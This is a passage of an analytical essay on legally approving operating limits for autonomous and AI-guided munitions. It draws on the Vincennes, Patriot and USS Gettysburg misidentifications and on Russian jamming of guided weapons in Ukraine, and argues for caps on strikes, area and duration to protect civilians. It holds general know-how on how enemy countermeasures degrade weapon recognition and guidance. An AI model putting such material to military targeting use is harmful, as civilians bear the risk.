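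The mistake about altitude is even harder to explain. A petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship at about 1,000 feet per mile. The ship's recordings showed it climbing, and it was above 13,000 feet when Rogers fired. A descent at the reported rate from 11,000 feet at 12 miles would have put it at 8,000 feet by nine miles. The petty officer's console and the senior air-defence officer's console both showed the correct altitude, but the senior officer passed on the reports without checking them. The large screens that the captain used could not show altitude in real time.

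The navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to examine the crew's behaviour. To explain it, they suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is already certain that an attack is under way may reject data that contradict it. Rogers fired two missiles, and all 290 people on board the airliner died.

Two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship during a battle and had not answered repeated warnings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe's own first public account had described the plane as diving and outside its normal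 air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

Crowe held Iran mainly responsible and said it was negligent that the airliner did not monitor the distress frequency and answer warnings. Investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, found that the airline crew were properly qualified and saw no sign that they were unfit to fly, according to *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989). ICAO's governing council attributed the loss to events and "errors in identification of the aircraft". Its resolution, reproduced in *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), also urged states to coordinate civil and military activities. An envelope for a warship near an airport could make such coordination a condition, for example by requiring a current flight schedule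 and a direct line to air traffic control.

### Assumed and actual conditions

The last column of the table is a judgement about what would probably have happened. No inquiry tested it.

| Conditions assumed | Conditions met | Who could have known | Would an envelope and monitor have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patriot:** heavy missile attack | Nine missiles among 41,000 friendly sorties | Air planners and headquarters | Probably, if the envelope had ruled out automatic fire in busy airspace |
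| **Patriot:** any anti-radiation missile in the world might appear | Only the Iraqi threat mattered | Intelligence staff | Probably, through narrower criteria; a monitor using the old ones would have seen nothing wrong |
| **Patriot:** working IFF and links to headquarters | A dead transponder, missing codes and a weak radio relay | The battery knew about its links; nobody knew about the transponder | Probably for the Tornado, if poor links had barred self-defence fire |
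| **Patriot:** a track represents a real object | Interference created a false missile | Perhaps testers beforehand; nobody in time | Only if each launch had needed separate confirmation |
| **Vincennes:** long warning on the open ocean | A shared airfield nearby and a gunfight under way | The commanders who sent the ship, and its captain | Perhaps, through better links to civil aviation |
| **Vincennes:** operators read their displays correctly | They reported a descent while the aircraft climbed | Anyone who checked a console | Not through operating limits, but an automatic "climbing" label might have helped |

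The envelope in the third row would have barred the battery from firing in self-defence while its links were poor, so it could have lost its radar and crew to a real missile. The army could have moved the battery, paired it with a better-connected one or kept its radar off until the equipment arrived, but each choice would have weakened the defence of the ground troops the battery was there to protect.

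An envelope might not have kept the Vincennes out of the Gulf either. Crowe acknowledged that geography could severely erode the advantages of Aegis when a ship operated close to an airfield. He still supported sending an Aegis cruiser, because Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles could reach a ship within seconds and Aegis offered the best defence against them. Commanders had accepted the mismatch for a serious reason, but a written envelope would at least have made them decide what extra precautions the ship needed.

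### How far the comparison holds

None of these systems used machine learning. An engineer could have read Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile and worked out that a descending Tornado might meet them. Nobody can do that with the example weapon's learned recogniser, but Patriot's history shows that readable rules do not help if nobody compares them with the local air traffic.

The Vincennes fits the comparison least well because Aegis was not choosing targets on its own, and the captain made the decision to fire. Its radar measured the airliner's altitude correctly, and Crowe stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crowded sea and the nearby airfield reduced the time available, but a crew can also misread a console far from land, so operating conditions were at most part of the cause.

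Several of Patriot's faults also occurred within the conditions it was designed for. Its main job was ballistic missile defence, and the false track appeared while it was doing that job. Its designers included IFF because they expected friendly aircraft. A legal review that approved Patriot for "ballistic missile defence in the presence of friendly aircraft" would therefore have covered both shootdowns. To exclude them, the reviewers would have had to limit the amount of traffic, the state of the IFF and the quality of the links. However strictly the army enforces an envelope, it offers no protection against a condition the envelope leaves out.

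### Training, procedure and "normal accidents"

Hawley puts much of the blame for the Patriot shootdowns on training. The army had shortened it after 1991, used less experienced crews and relied on drills that rewarded following steps over judging targets. People are also bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right and intervening within a minute when it is wrong. Better training might well have prevented both losses. A more sceptical crew might have waited for the Tornado to change course, and a headquarters officer who remembered the effect of automatic mode would not have ordered the launchers to ready status.

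This explanation overlaps with the case for an envelope, because the crew had trained for different conditions from those they met. According to the British inquiry, they had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq. Even with training, safety depends on each person remembering the right thing under pressure. A technical lock removes that dependence, but it doesn't prepare a crew for cases where the lock itself is wrong.

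Faulty procedures also contributed to the Tornado shootdown. The aircraft followed the published route and height for its return, but whoever set them had not considered where the Patriot batteries were. A safer route might have saved the airmen without any change to the weapon. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for this reason. An envelope could require such corridors, but an army can also set them up without an envelope.

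The most pessimistic explanation is the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which Hawley applies to Patriot. In some complex systems, parts interact in unexpected ways, and one step triggers the next too quickly for people to intervene. Perrow calls such systems tightly coupled and regards occasional accidents in them as inevitable. On this view, a run-time monitor is one more part that can interact badly with the others.

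The F/A-18 case supports that worry. Commanders introduced the standby rule to prevent another mistake like the Tornado shootdown, but under that rule "ready" also meant "fire". At least one officer did not know this or had forgotten it, and White died. Anyone who adds a monitor to a weapon should test the two together, including what the crew believe each command does. A safer design would have kept readiness and permission to fire separate, so that preparing a launcher could never release a missile.

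Still, "inevitable" is too strong. Hawley says specialists can predict what kinds of mistakes people will make with automation much better than how many they will make or when, and the 1992 paper is good evidence for this. The ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles was also foreseeable before the invasion. Perrow's theory gives good reason to expect that some accidents will remain after an army has written an envelope, but it doesn't justify ignoring the ones the army can foresee.

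### USS Gettysburg

The US Navy repeated several of these mistakes in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s returning to a carrier in the Red Sea. The crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that was attacking the ships. Both people aboard the jet ejected before the cruiser's missile hit it. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

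The navy published its findings a year later. In its summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), it blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion and the failure of people on the cruiser to challenge a bad decision forcefully enough. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", a much harsher verdict than Rogers received in 1988.

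The ship's IFF also had intermittent faults, and Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that crew members believed that both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown". For almost five minutes after the first report of a launch, the officer overseeing the battle did not order a cease-fire.

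A monitor would have been easier to build here than in any of the other cases. The Gettysburg could have tested its IFF every few minutes against a known friendly aircraft, such as its own helicopter, and put a warning on every screen if the test failed. After the Tornado's loss, the head of RAF Strike Command had recommended a similar check between each aircraft and a control station after take-off. A warning should not automatically have stopped the ship from firing, since real missiles had been coming in that night. But the crew would have known that "unknown" might mean "friendly", and they could have made a voice call to the carrier to find out which jets were still in the air.

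The navy later found that the software problem behind the IFF faults affected other ships, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Whoever approved the system would therefore have had to restrict its use on every affected ship, not just one cruiser, until the repair was complete.

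## Whether an enemy who adapts makes the envelope worthless

No enemy caused the Tornado's dead transponder or the false track that, in Hawley's account, led a Patriot missile to Nathan White's jet. In a longer war, an enemy will study how a weapon fails and try to make it fail again. That prospect is the basis of an objection to operating envelopes as a whole:

1. An envelope protects people only against conditions that someone thought to list.
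2. Enemies look for conditions that nobody listed.
3. Run-time monitors miss many of these.
4. The approval therefore covers the conditions the weapon is least likely to meet.

The opening premise is too broad. An envelope forbids use in any condition it does not list, so under the sample approval a commander who learns of an unfamiliar camouflage net may not launch. But somebody has to notice the net, and the results on detectors give little reason to rely on the weapon to do so. Some limits, such as a cap on the number of strikes, also do not need a list of conditions.

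Enemies look for gaps, but the objection holds only if they find them quickly. The weapon will spend most of its service life in conditions like those of its tests if an enemy takes three years to defeat its recogniser, but very little of it if the enemy takes a fortnight.

### What jamming did to guided weapons in Ukraine

The best public evidence on how fast an enemy can adapt concerns satellite guidance. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to a set of coordinates. In 2014 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, rated a new version effective and put its reliability at 97%, against a requirement of 90%. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post in 2024, Russian jamming reduced the share of Excalibur shells that hit their targets from more than half in early 2023 to less than 10% some months later. Business Insider's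 *Russia's Jamming of American Weapons in Ukraine* reports that Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in March 2024 of a steeper fall, from 70% to 6% in six weeks.

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Reliability is the share of shells that function as built, and a shell that does so can still miss when a jammer drowns out its satellite signal. The two combat series also differ in where they start and how fast they fall. According to the Ukrainian assessments, gunners fired far fewer shells later on and many landed unobserved, so a figure like 6% is less exact than it looks. There is little doubt that accuracy collapsed, since Ukrainian gunners largely gave up the shell (it was also slow to program) and Washington stopped sending it.

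The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, had a more mixed record. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* traces it to the 1991 Gulf War, after which American forces wanted a precision weapon that worked in all weathers. Ukraine received the kits in February 2023. Within weeks, Russian jamming of the satellite navigation lowered success rates, and bombs missed by anything from 20 m to about 1.2 km. The upper figure is slightly worse than the error at full range of the Orkan rockets, which the Yugoslavia tribunal found incapable of hitting specific targets. The manufacturer delivered a more resistant version in May, but Russia stepped up its jamming, and hit rates reached their lowest point in July. For much of the year, more than 60% of the bombs still hit.

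Another American bomb, the GBU-39, did better still, with nearly 90% of those dropped from aircraft hitting their targets, according to the Ukrainian assessments. The manufacturer then adapted it for launch from the ground, and that version did badly. In April 2024 the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Bill LaPlante, blamed the failure of a newly adapted weapon on jamming and other causes. Defense One's *Another US precision-guided weapon falls prey to Russian electronic warfare, US says* (2024) identified the weapon as probably the ground-launched GBU-39. A reviewer who had applied the aircraft version's approval to the ground version would have been badly wrong.

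Weapon makers also adapt to the enemy's countermeasures. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from 3 December, describes how journalists at Texty.org.ua counted craters from Russian guided bombs on satellite images. In an area near Selydove in June 2025, they found 704 craters, of which 285 lay outside open fields. That was 1.3 times the roughly 218 expected there if the bombs had fallen at random. On another part of the front, between May and July 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5. The journalists attribute the higher ratio to better anti-jamming antennas. Observers had found antennas with eight elements instead of four by March 2024 and with twelve by April 2025, and a sixteen-element type has since gone into mass production. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, perhaps because Ukrainian jammers were catching up.

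The journalists stress that they do not know where the Russians were aiming. The ratio also depends on the landscape, which weakens the comparison further. Even if every bomb in the 2025 area had landed outside the fields, the ratio there would have been only 704 / 218 ≈ 3.2. The 2026 area reached 3.5, so fields must cover more of it, and some of the rise may come from this difference in landscape rather than from the antennas, though an improvement is still the most likely explanation.

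Patt told Congress that a new weapon's peak performance lasts about two weeks. Ukrainian officials expected weapons that worked in 2024 to become much less effective within a year. The full test programme for the example weapon takes six months, so by Patt's figure the enemy would have adapted long before the review ended. The JDAM and the GBU-39 are reasons not to treat two weeks as a general rule. All of these cases also involve a radio signal that an enemy can jam, which is easier than defeating a recogniser the enemy may never have captured.

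The hit rates also don't show where the other shells landed, which matters most to a legal reviewer. A miss of 1.2 km near a town is more likely to harm civilians than a miss of 20 m in a ploughed field.

### Learned guidance as the answer to jamming

Armies have responded to jamming partly by moving the last stage of guidance onto the weapon. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a small attack drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. Dozens of units already use it. A pilot flies the drone towards the target and selects it on a screen. An onboard computer then steers for the last 500 m, using a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. In a field outside Kyiv, NPR's reporter watched the drone follow an old car along a dirt road after the pilot had let go of the stick.

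This drone is not an autonomous weapon as defined here, because a human selects the target. Its envelope is close to the narrowest an army could write for learned guidance. At the example weapon's speed of 50 m/s, the drone would cover 500 m in ten seconds, just after a person has looked at the target.

Russia has gone further, at least in design. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The report does not establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. Kryzhanivska also reports analysts' warning that Russia has been flying jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. In September, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), another Ukrainian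 report, judged that AI could help drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but could not yet fully replace the operator.

Makers of learned guidance value it because it is hard to jam, and there is no reason to doubt that it is. But a weapon that steers by what its sensors detect gives the enemy a reason to manipulate what those sensors detect. Neither side seems to have published hit rates for learned guidance in combat, let alone counts of false engagements, so there are not yet figures like those for Excalibur to show how it performs against such countermeasures.

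### New nets and the same tractors

An enemy who hides launchers is usually trying to save them. A new net over a launcher does not change how a tractor two fields away looks, so the rate at which the weapon mistakes tractors for launchers may stay the same as in the tests. The objection does not account for the fact that the approval's most important figure, the false-engagement rate against look-alikes, depends mainly on civilian machines, which farmers do not disguise to confuse a weapon.

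That is some comfort, but less than it seems. Suppose that over a campaign the example weapons come across 100 launchers and 900 tractors, and that the recogniser attacks 90% of the launchers and 1% of the tractors. They make 90 correct strikes and 9 false ones, so 9% of the strikes are false. Now the enemy introduces a net that cuts recognition of launchers to 10%:

| | Before the net | After the net |
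|---|---|---|
| Strikes on launchers | 90 | 10 |
| Strikes on tractors | 9 | 9 |
| Share of strikes that are false | 9% | 47% |

The error rate against tractors is still 1%, as approved, but the army now kills the same number of farmers for a ninth of the military gain. Article 51 requires weighing expected civilian harm against the anticipated advantage, so an attack that was lawful in March could be unlawful in April. Reviewers should therefore track missed launchers as well as false engagements, and reopen the approval if misses rise sharply.

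Some countermeasures endanger civilians directly, such as false navigation signals or smoke that obscures tractors and launchers alike. The army's own response may be more dangerous. If the enemy starts hiding launchers under farm tarpaulins, the obvious fix is to retrain the recogniser to attack things under farm tarpaulins. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I allows camouflage and decoys but forbids killing an enemy by feigning civilian status, so a crew that disguises its launcher as a farm lorry and then fires may break the law. Whether or not the disguise is lawful, the retrained weapon would endanger farmers with real lorries.

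Retraining a model to recognise the enemy's latest disguise can also make it perform worse elsewhere. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that developers who keep tuning a model for one narrow setting can fit it too closely to that setting, so that it does worse in places that were in its training data but that nobody tested in the field. A recogniser retrained every month for one stretch of front could therefore perform poorly on the next stretch.

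The conclusion that an approval covers the least likely conditions is therefore too strong. The weapon will still encounter summer, open fields and ordinary tractors whatever the enemy does. The enemy can, however, change how launchers look, whether the sensors and links work, and when and where the two sides meet.

### Roads, battlefields and the August 2026 study

Research on a different kind of military software supports both the objection and part of the answer to it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to assess how well they work for agentic AI, meaning software that pursues a goal through steps it chooses itself, with tools and a memory. The paper covers systems that help commanders plan and direct operations. It does not cover munitions, and it excludes conventional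 machine learning, which would include the example weapon's recogniser.

They observe that developers can largely state a car's operational design domain in advance, in terms of weather, road classes and speeds. A command system works in a contested space that is hard to describe this way, and an adversary is trying to mislead the system. They suggest that testers still declare a bounded mission, draw test scenarios from it and measure their coverage against it.

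This is workable, but it changes the meaning of "coverage". The tests behind the sample approval covered all 48 permitted combinations, or 100%. The figure would still be 100% if the enemy invented ten new decoys the next morning, because coverage is measured against the list of permitted combinations rather than everything the weapon might encounter in the war.

One of their illustrations shows how a list can mislead even without an inventive enemy. A planning system proposes two moves: sending a maintenance unit to another support area, and removing the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would file both under "unit reassignment" and test only one. The term "tested decoys" in the example weapon's envelope could hide the same mistake if the testers had used one inflatable launcher to represent all decoys.

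Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about how such a system behaves, but could support narrower ones if the methods mature. A developer might show that a system is trustworthy for one role in one context, or that a separate checker compares high-consequence actions with explicit rules and blocks those that break them. For questions that testing cannot settle, Richard and colleagues propose defining in advance when the evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

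A munition's recogniser with fixed parameters is easier to test because it keeps no memory between missions and uses no outside tools, but it faces the same enemy. The review's doubts about specifying contested conditions therefore apply to the example weapon almost unchanged, and its case for narrow claims probably applies more strongly. However, it is a review of methods, not a trial of any system.

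### Limits that hold when recognition fails

The best answer to the objection relies on limits that don't depend on recognition. Suppose the reviewers raise the sample approval's limit from four weapons to twenty, each of which can strike once. However well the enemy's deception works, the weapons can make at most twenty strikes, all within the same 100 km² if the area limit holds.

The reasoning is short. If N is the number of strikes, p the chance that a strike is a false engagement and h the number of civilians harmed in a false engagement, the expected harm is

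N × p × h.

Testing is meant to supply p, but nobody knows p once the enemy has adapted. Even with no information about the recogniser, p cannot be more than 1, so the harm cannot exceed N × h, where h is the value for the worst place in the area.

Setting p to 1 is less extreme than it sounds, because all twenty weapons run the same software and a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest. If each weapon instead made independent mistakes 1% of the time, all twenty would almost never be wrong at once.

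Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, give this reply a theoretical basis. They treat risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, and they think a highly unpredictable weapon with a negligible actual impact might be acceptable under certain conditions. They also count the strength of the underlying knowledge as a separate factor, which makes a cap attractive because it requires so little knowledge.

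Whether this is reassuring depends on the place. The figures below are calculated from the example weapon's 30 m danger radius and invented populations, without accounting for the protection that walls give.

| Where the twenty weapons search | People in range of each strike | Total for twenty strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea, watched and clear of civilian ships (a version that attacks warships) | 0 | 0 |
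| Evacuated farmland where 100 people remain, strikes at random | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| The same farmland, every strike on an occupied tractor | 1 | 20 |
| A town with 5,000 people per km², strikes at random | 14 | About 280 |
| The same town, every strike on a full bus | 50 | 1,000 |

The cap of 20 strikes is very reassuring at sea but close to worthless in the town, where 20 strikes could still be a massacre. The farmland rows differ by a factor of several hundred. The higher one is the better guide, because a failing recogniser strikes things that resemble vehicles, which are more likely to have people in them than places struck at random.

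A low total does not make an attack lawful either. If a commander has reason to think that recognition has failed and sends the weapon over two working tractors, the attack is no longer directed at a specific military objective, and Article 51 prohibits it even if only two people are at risk. In an area that holds only enemy equipment, the commander has already distinguished military objectives from civilians by choosing the area. This is a good reason for the ICRC's proposal, quoted by Persi Paoli and colleagues, to pair such caps with a restriction to places without civilians, since either measure is much weaker alone.

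The three caps are not equally secure. The cap on strikes is secure because a warhead explodes only once. The cap on duration is nearly as secure if the weapon uses its own clock and accepts no outside time signal, and the weapon will eventually run out of fuel in any case.

The area limit is the weak one, because the weapon has to know where it is to obey it. At 50 m/s it can fly 120 km in 40 minutes, so a munition that lost all navigation could come down anywhere in a circle of about 45,000 km². Earlier sections relied on inertial navigation to prevent this, but Excalibur also had an inertial unit, according to DOT&E, and jamming still defeated it. An army should therefore measure how far its back-up navigation drifts under jamming before it promises to keep a weapon inside a 10 km square. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that the British Storm Shadow missile is less vulnerable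 because it has two means of navigation besides satellites, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. A weapon that has lost all its navigation references should not be allowed to strike.

A cap of twenty strikes per operation also leaves a gap, because it allows 480 in a day if headquarters calls each hour a new operation. The useful limit is on the number of strikes allowed before somebody has looked at the results.

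### Pressure to widen the limits

If the envelope is enforced even when the enemy adapts, the weapon will often be grounded. Suppose the approval sets five launch conditions, each of which is met 80% of the time, independently of the others. All five are met 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. If the enemy finds a cheap way to reduce one of them to 10%, such as parking a jammer in every district, the weapon can be launched only 0.8⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 4% of the time. An army that has bought a few thousand of these weapons will object.

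Soldiers tend to drop a weapon that keeps failing. LaPlante said of troops in combat that "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside". The replacement may be worse for civilians. In January 2024, according to The Washington Post, Ukraine's military command responded to the jamming of guided rockets by asking its allies for M26 rockets, which scatter submunitions over a wide area and can't be jammed because they are unguided. An officer arguing for a wider envelope could cite this as evidence that the learned munition, even in untested conditions, is still the more careful choice. That will sometimes be true, but it has to be shown by comparing the two weapons over the ground in question, and each must be lawful there in its own right.

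Widening an envelope properly requires testing the new condition, which makes the objection about speed a serious one. Adding one countermeasure level to the sample approval would take as long as adding snow cover, which is 90 days of flying for four teams. At Patt's figure of two weeks per countermeasure, the enemy could go through six new ones in that time. A mixed sample of 300 runs takes less than four days and could keep up, but it supports only an average for that mix. A state that wants to keep up with the enemy will have to accept weaker evidence about recognition, and should compensate with tighter caps.

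Governments will be tempted to skip even the short tests. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that uncertainty about what these weapons can do may lead governments to overestimate them for fear of falling behind, and to look for conflicts in which to try them out. The Patriot's automatic mode is a warning that such limits can erode without an enemy defeating them. The initial guidance was not to use it, but its use became routine.

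### False assurance and an enemy who reads the limits

An approval can also do harm by creating false confidence. Richard and colleagues worry most about cases in which no sound argument connects the claims to the evidence, which creates an "appearance of assurance". The sample approval could easily become such a case. It has a precise claim (below 1% per run) and extensive evidence (14,400 runs), but the evidence supports the claim only if the enemy still looks and behaves as in the tests, and six weeks into a campaign that may be false. A commander who reads "14,400 runs" will probably still feel safer than one who has no document.

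Part of the remedy is to print the assumption beside the number. The approval could give the dates of the newest countermeasure in the tests and the newest one seen at the front. If the first date is February and the second is June, a commander with no training in statistics can see that the tests did not include the newest countermeasure.

Field results are a less dependable remedy than they appear. The Ukrainian assessments had their poorest data on Excalibur when it was performing worst, because crews had nearly stopped firing it. An army that waits for a solid sample of failures may therefore never get one.

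An enemy can learn the weapon's limits and shelter beyond them. If the weapon never strikes in villages, launchers will move into villages. Keeping the limits secret delays this but does not prevent it, because the enemy can infer them from its losses. Suppose a launcher in an open field has a 50% chance of being hit on any day. If the risk were the same in villages, the probability that ten launchers could each spend a day in a village without any being hit would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. An enemy who sees all ten survive will conclude that the weapon does not strike in villages.

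Under the law, much of the blame for this falls on the enemy. Additional Protocol I forbids parties to use civilians as shields and requires them, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas. Under the Protocol, a breach by one side does not release the other from its duties towards civilians. Every protective rule creates this incentive, including the one that protects hospitals, and few people would drop that rule because some armies abuse it. The limit may still have some military use, because an enemy who is afraid to move a launcher out of a village has fewer places to fire it from. But the villagers are worse off than before if the army then attacks the launcher with artillery.

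Some limits help an enemy more than others. Knowing that the weapon searches a 10 km square for 40 minutes is of little use to a launcher crew who do not know which square, or when. But if the crew know that the weapon is barred from striking in snow or villages, they can park there to avoid attack. States could therefore publish their limits on area, time and number, so that other governments can hold them to those limits, and disclose the rest only to reviewers and commanders.

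### Which limits survive

| Limit | What an adapting enemy can do | Does it still protect civilians? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikes and size of warhead | Nothing | Yes, up to the cap |
| Duration | Very little, if the clock is internal | Yes |
| Area | Jam or falsify navigation | Yes, if an independent check works under jamming |
| No civilians present | Move in among them | Yes, while somebody is watching the area |
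| Weather, season and terrain | Wait for snow or choose other ground | Yes, but the weapon flies less often |
| Error rate against look-alikes | Degrade the sensors or provoke hasty retraining | Until either happens |
| List of tested countermeasures | Use one that is not on it | Not once the enemy does |
| Alarm for unfamiliar images | Keep the images familiar | Not reliably |

The limits in the upper rows restrict what the weapon can reach, which the enemy has little control over. The limits in the last three rows depend on how things look to the weapon, and the enemy can change that at will. An enemy who adapts would make an envelope worthless if it contained only these recognition limits.

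This suggests writing two envelopes into one approval. The wider one relies on the recogniser and applies while the evidence about it is current. The narrower one assumes that the recogniser has failed. With invented numbers again, the extra paragraph might read:

> (13) If headquarters learns of an enemy countermeasure not listed in Annex C, paragraph 3 no longer permits a launch in any area where the enemy could be using it. Until the reviewers approve new test results, the commander may launch there only if continuous observation gives good reason to believe that the whole area contains no civilians, civilian vehicles or friendly forces. The commander may launch no more than four weapons before someone has examined where each one struck.

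This paragraph would ground the weapon over farmland with two working tractors. The weapon could fly there again after four days if the reviewers accepted a mixed sample of 300 clean runs against the new countermeasure, or after three months if they insisted on the full set. The paragraph also offers no protection against a countermeasure that headquarters has not yet heard of. Until headquarters learns of it, the only protections left are the cap on strikes and the commander's knowledge of the ground.
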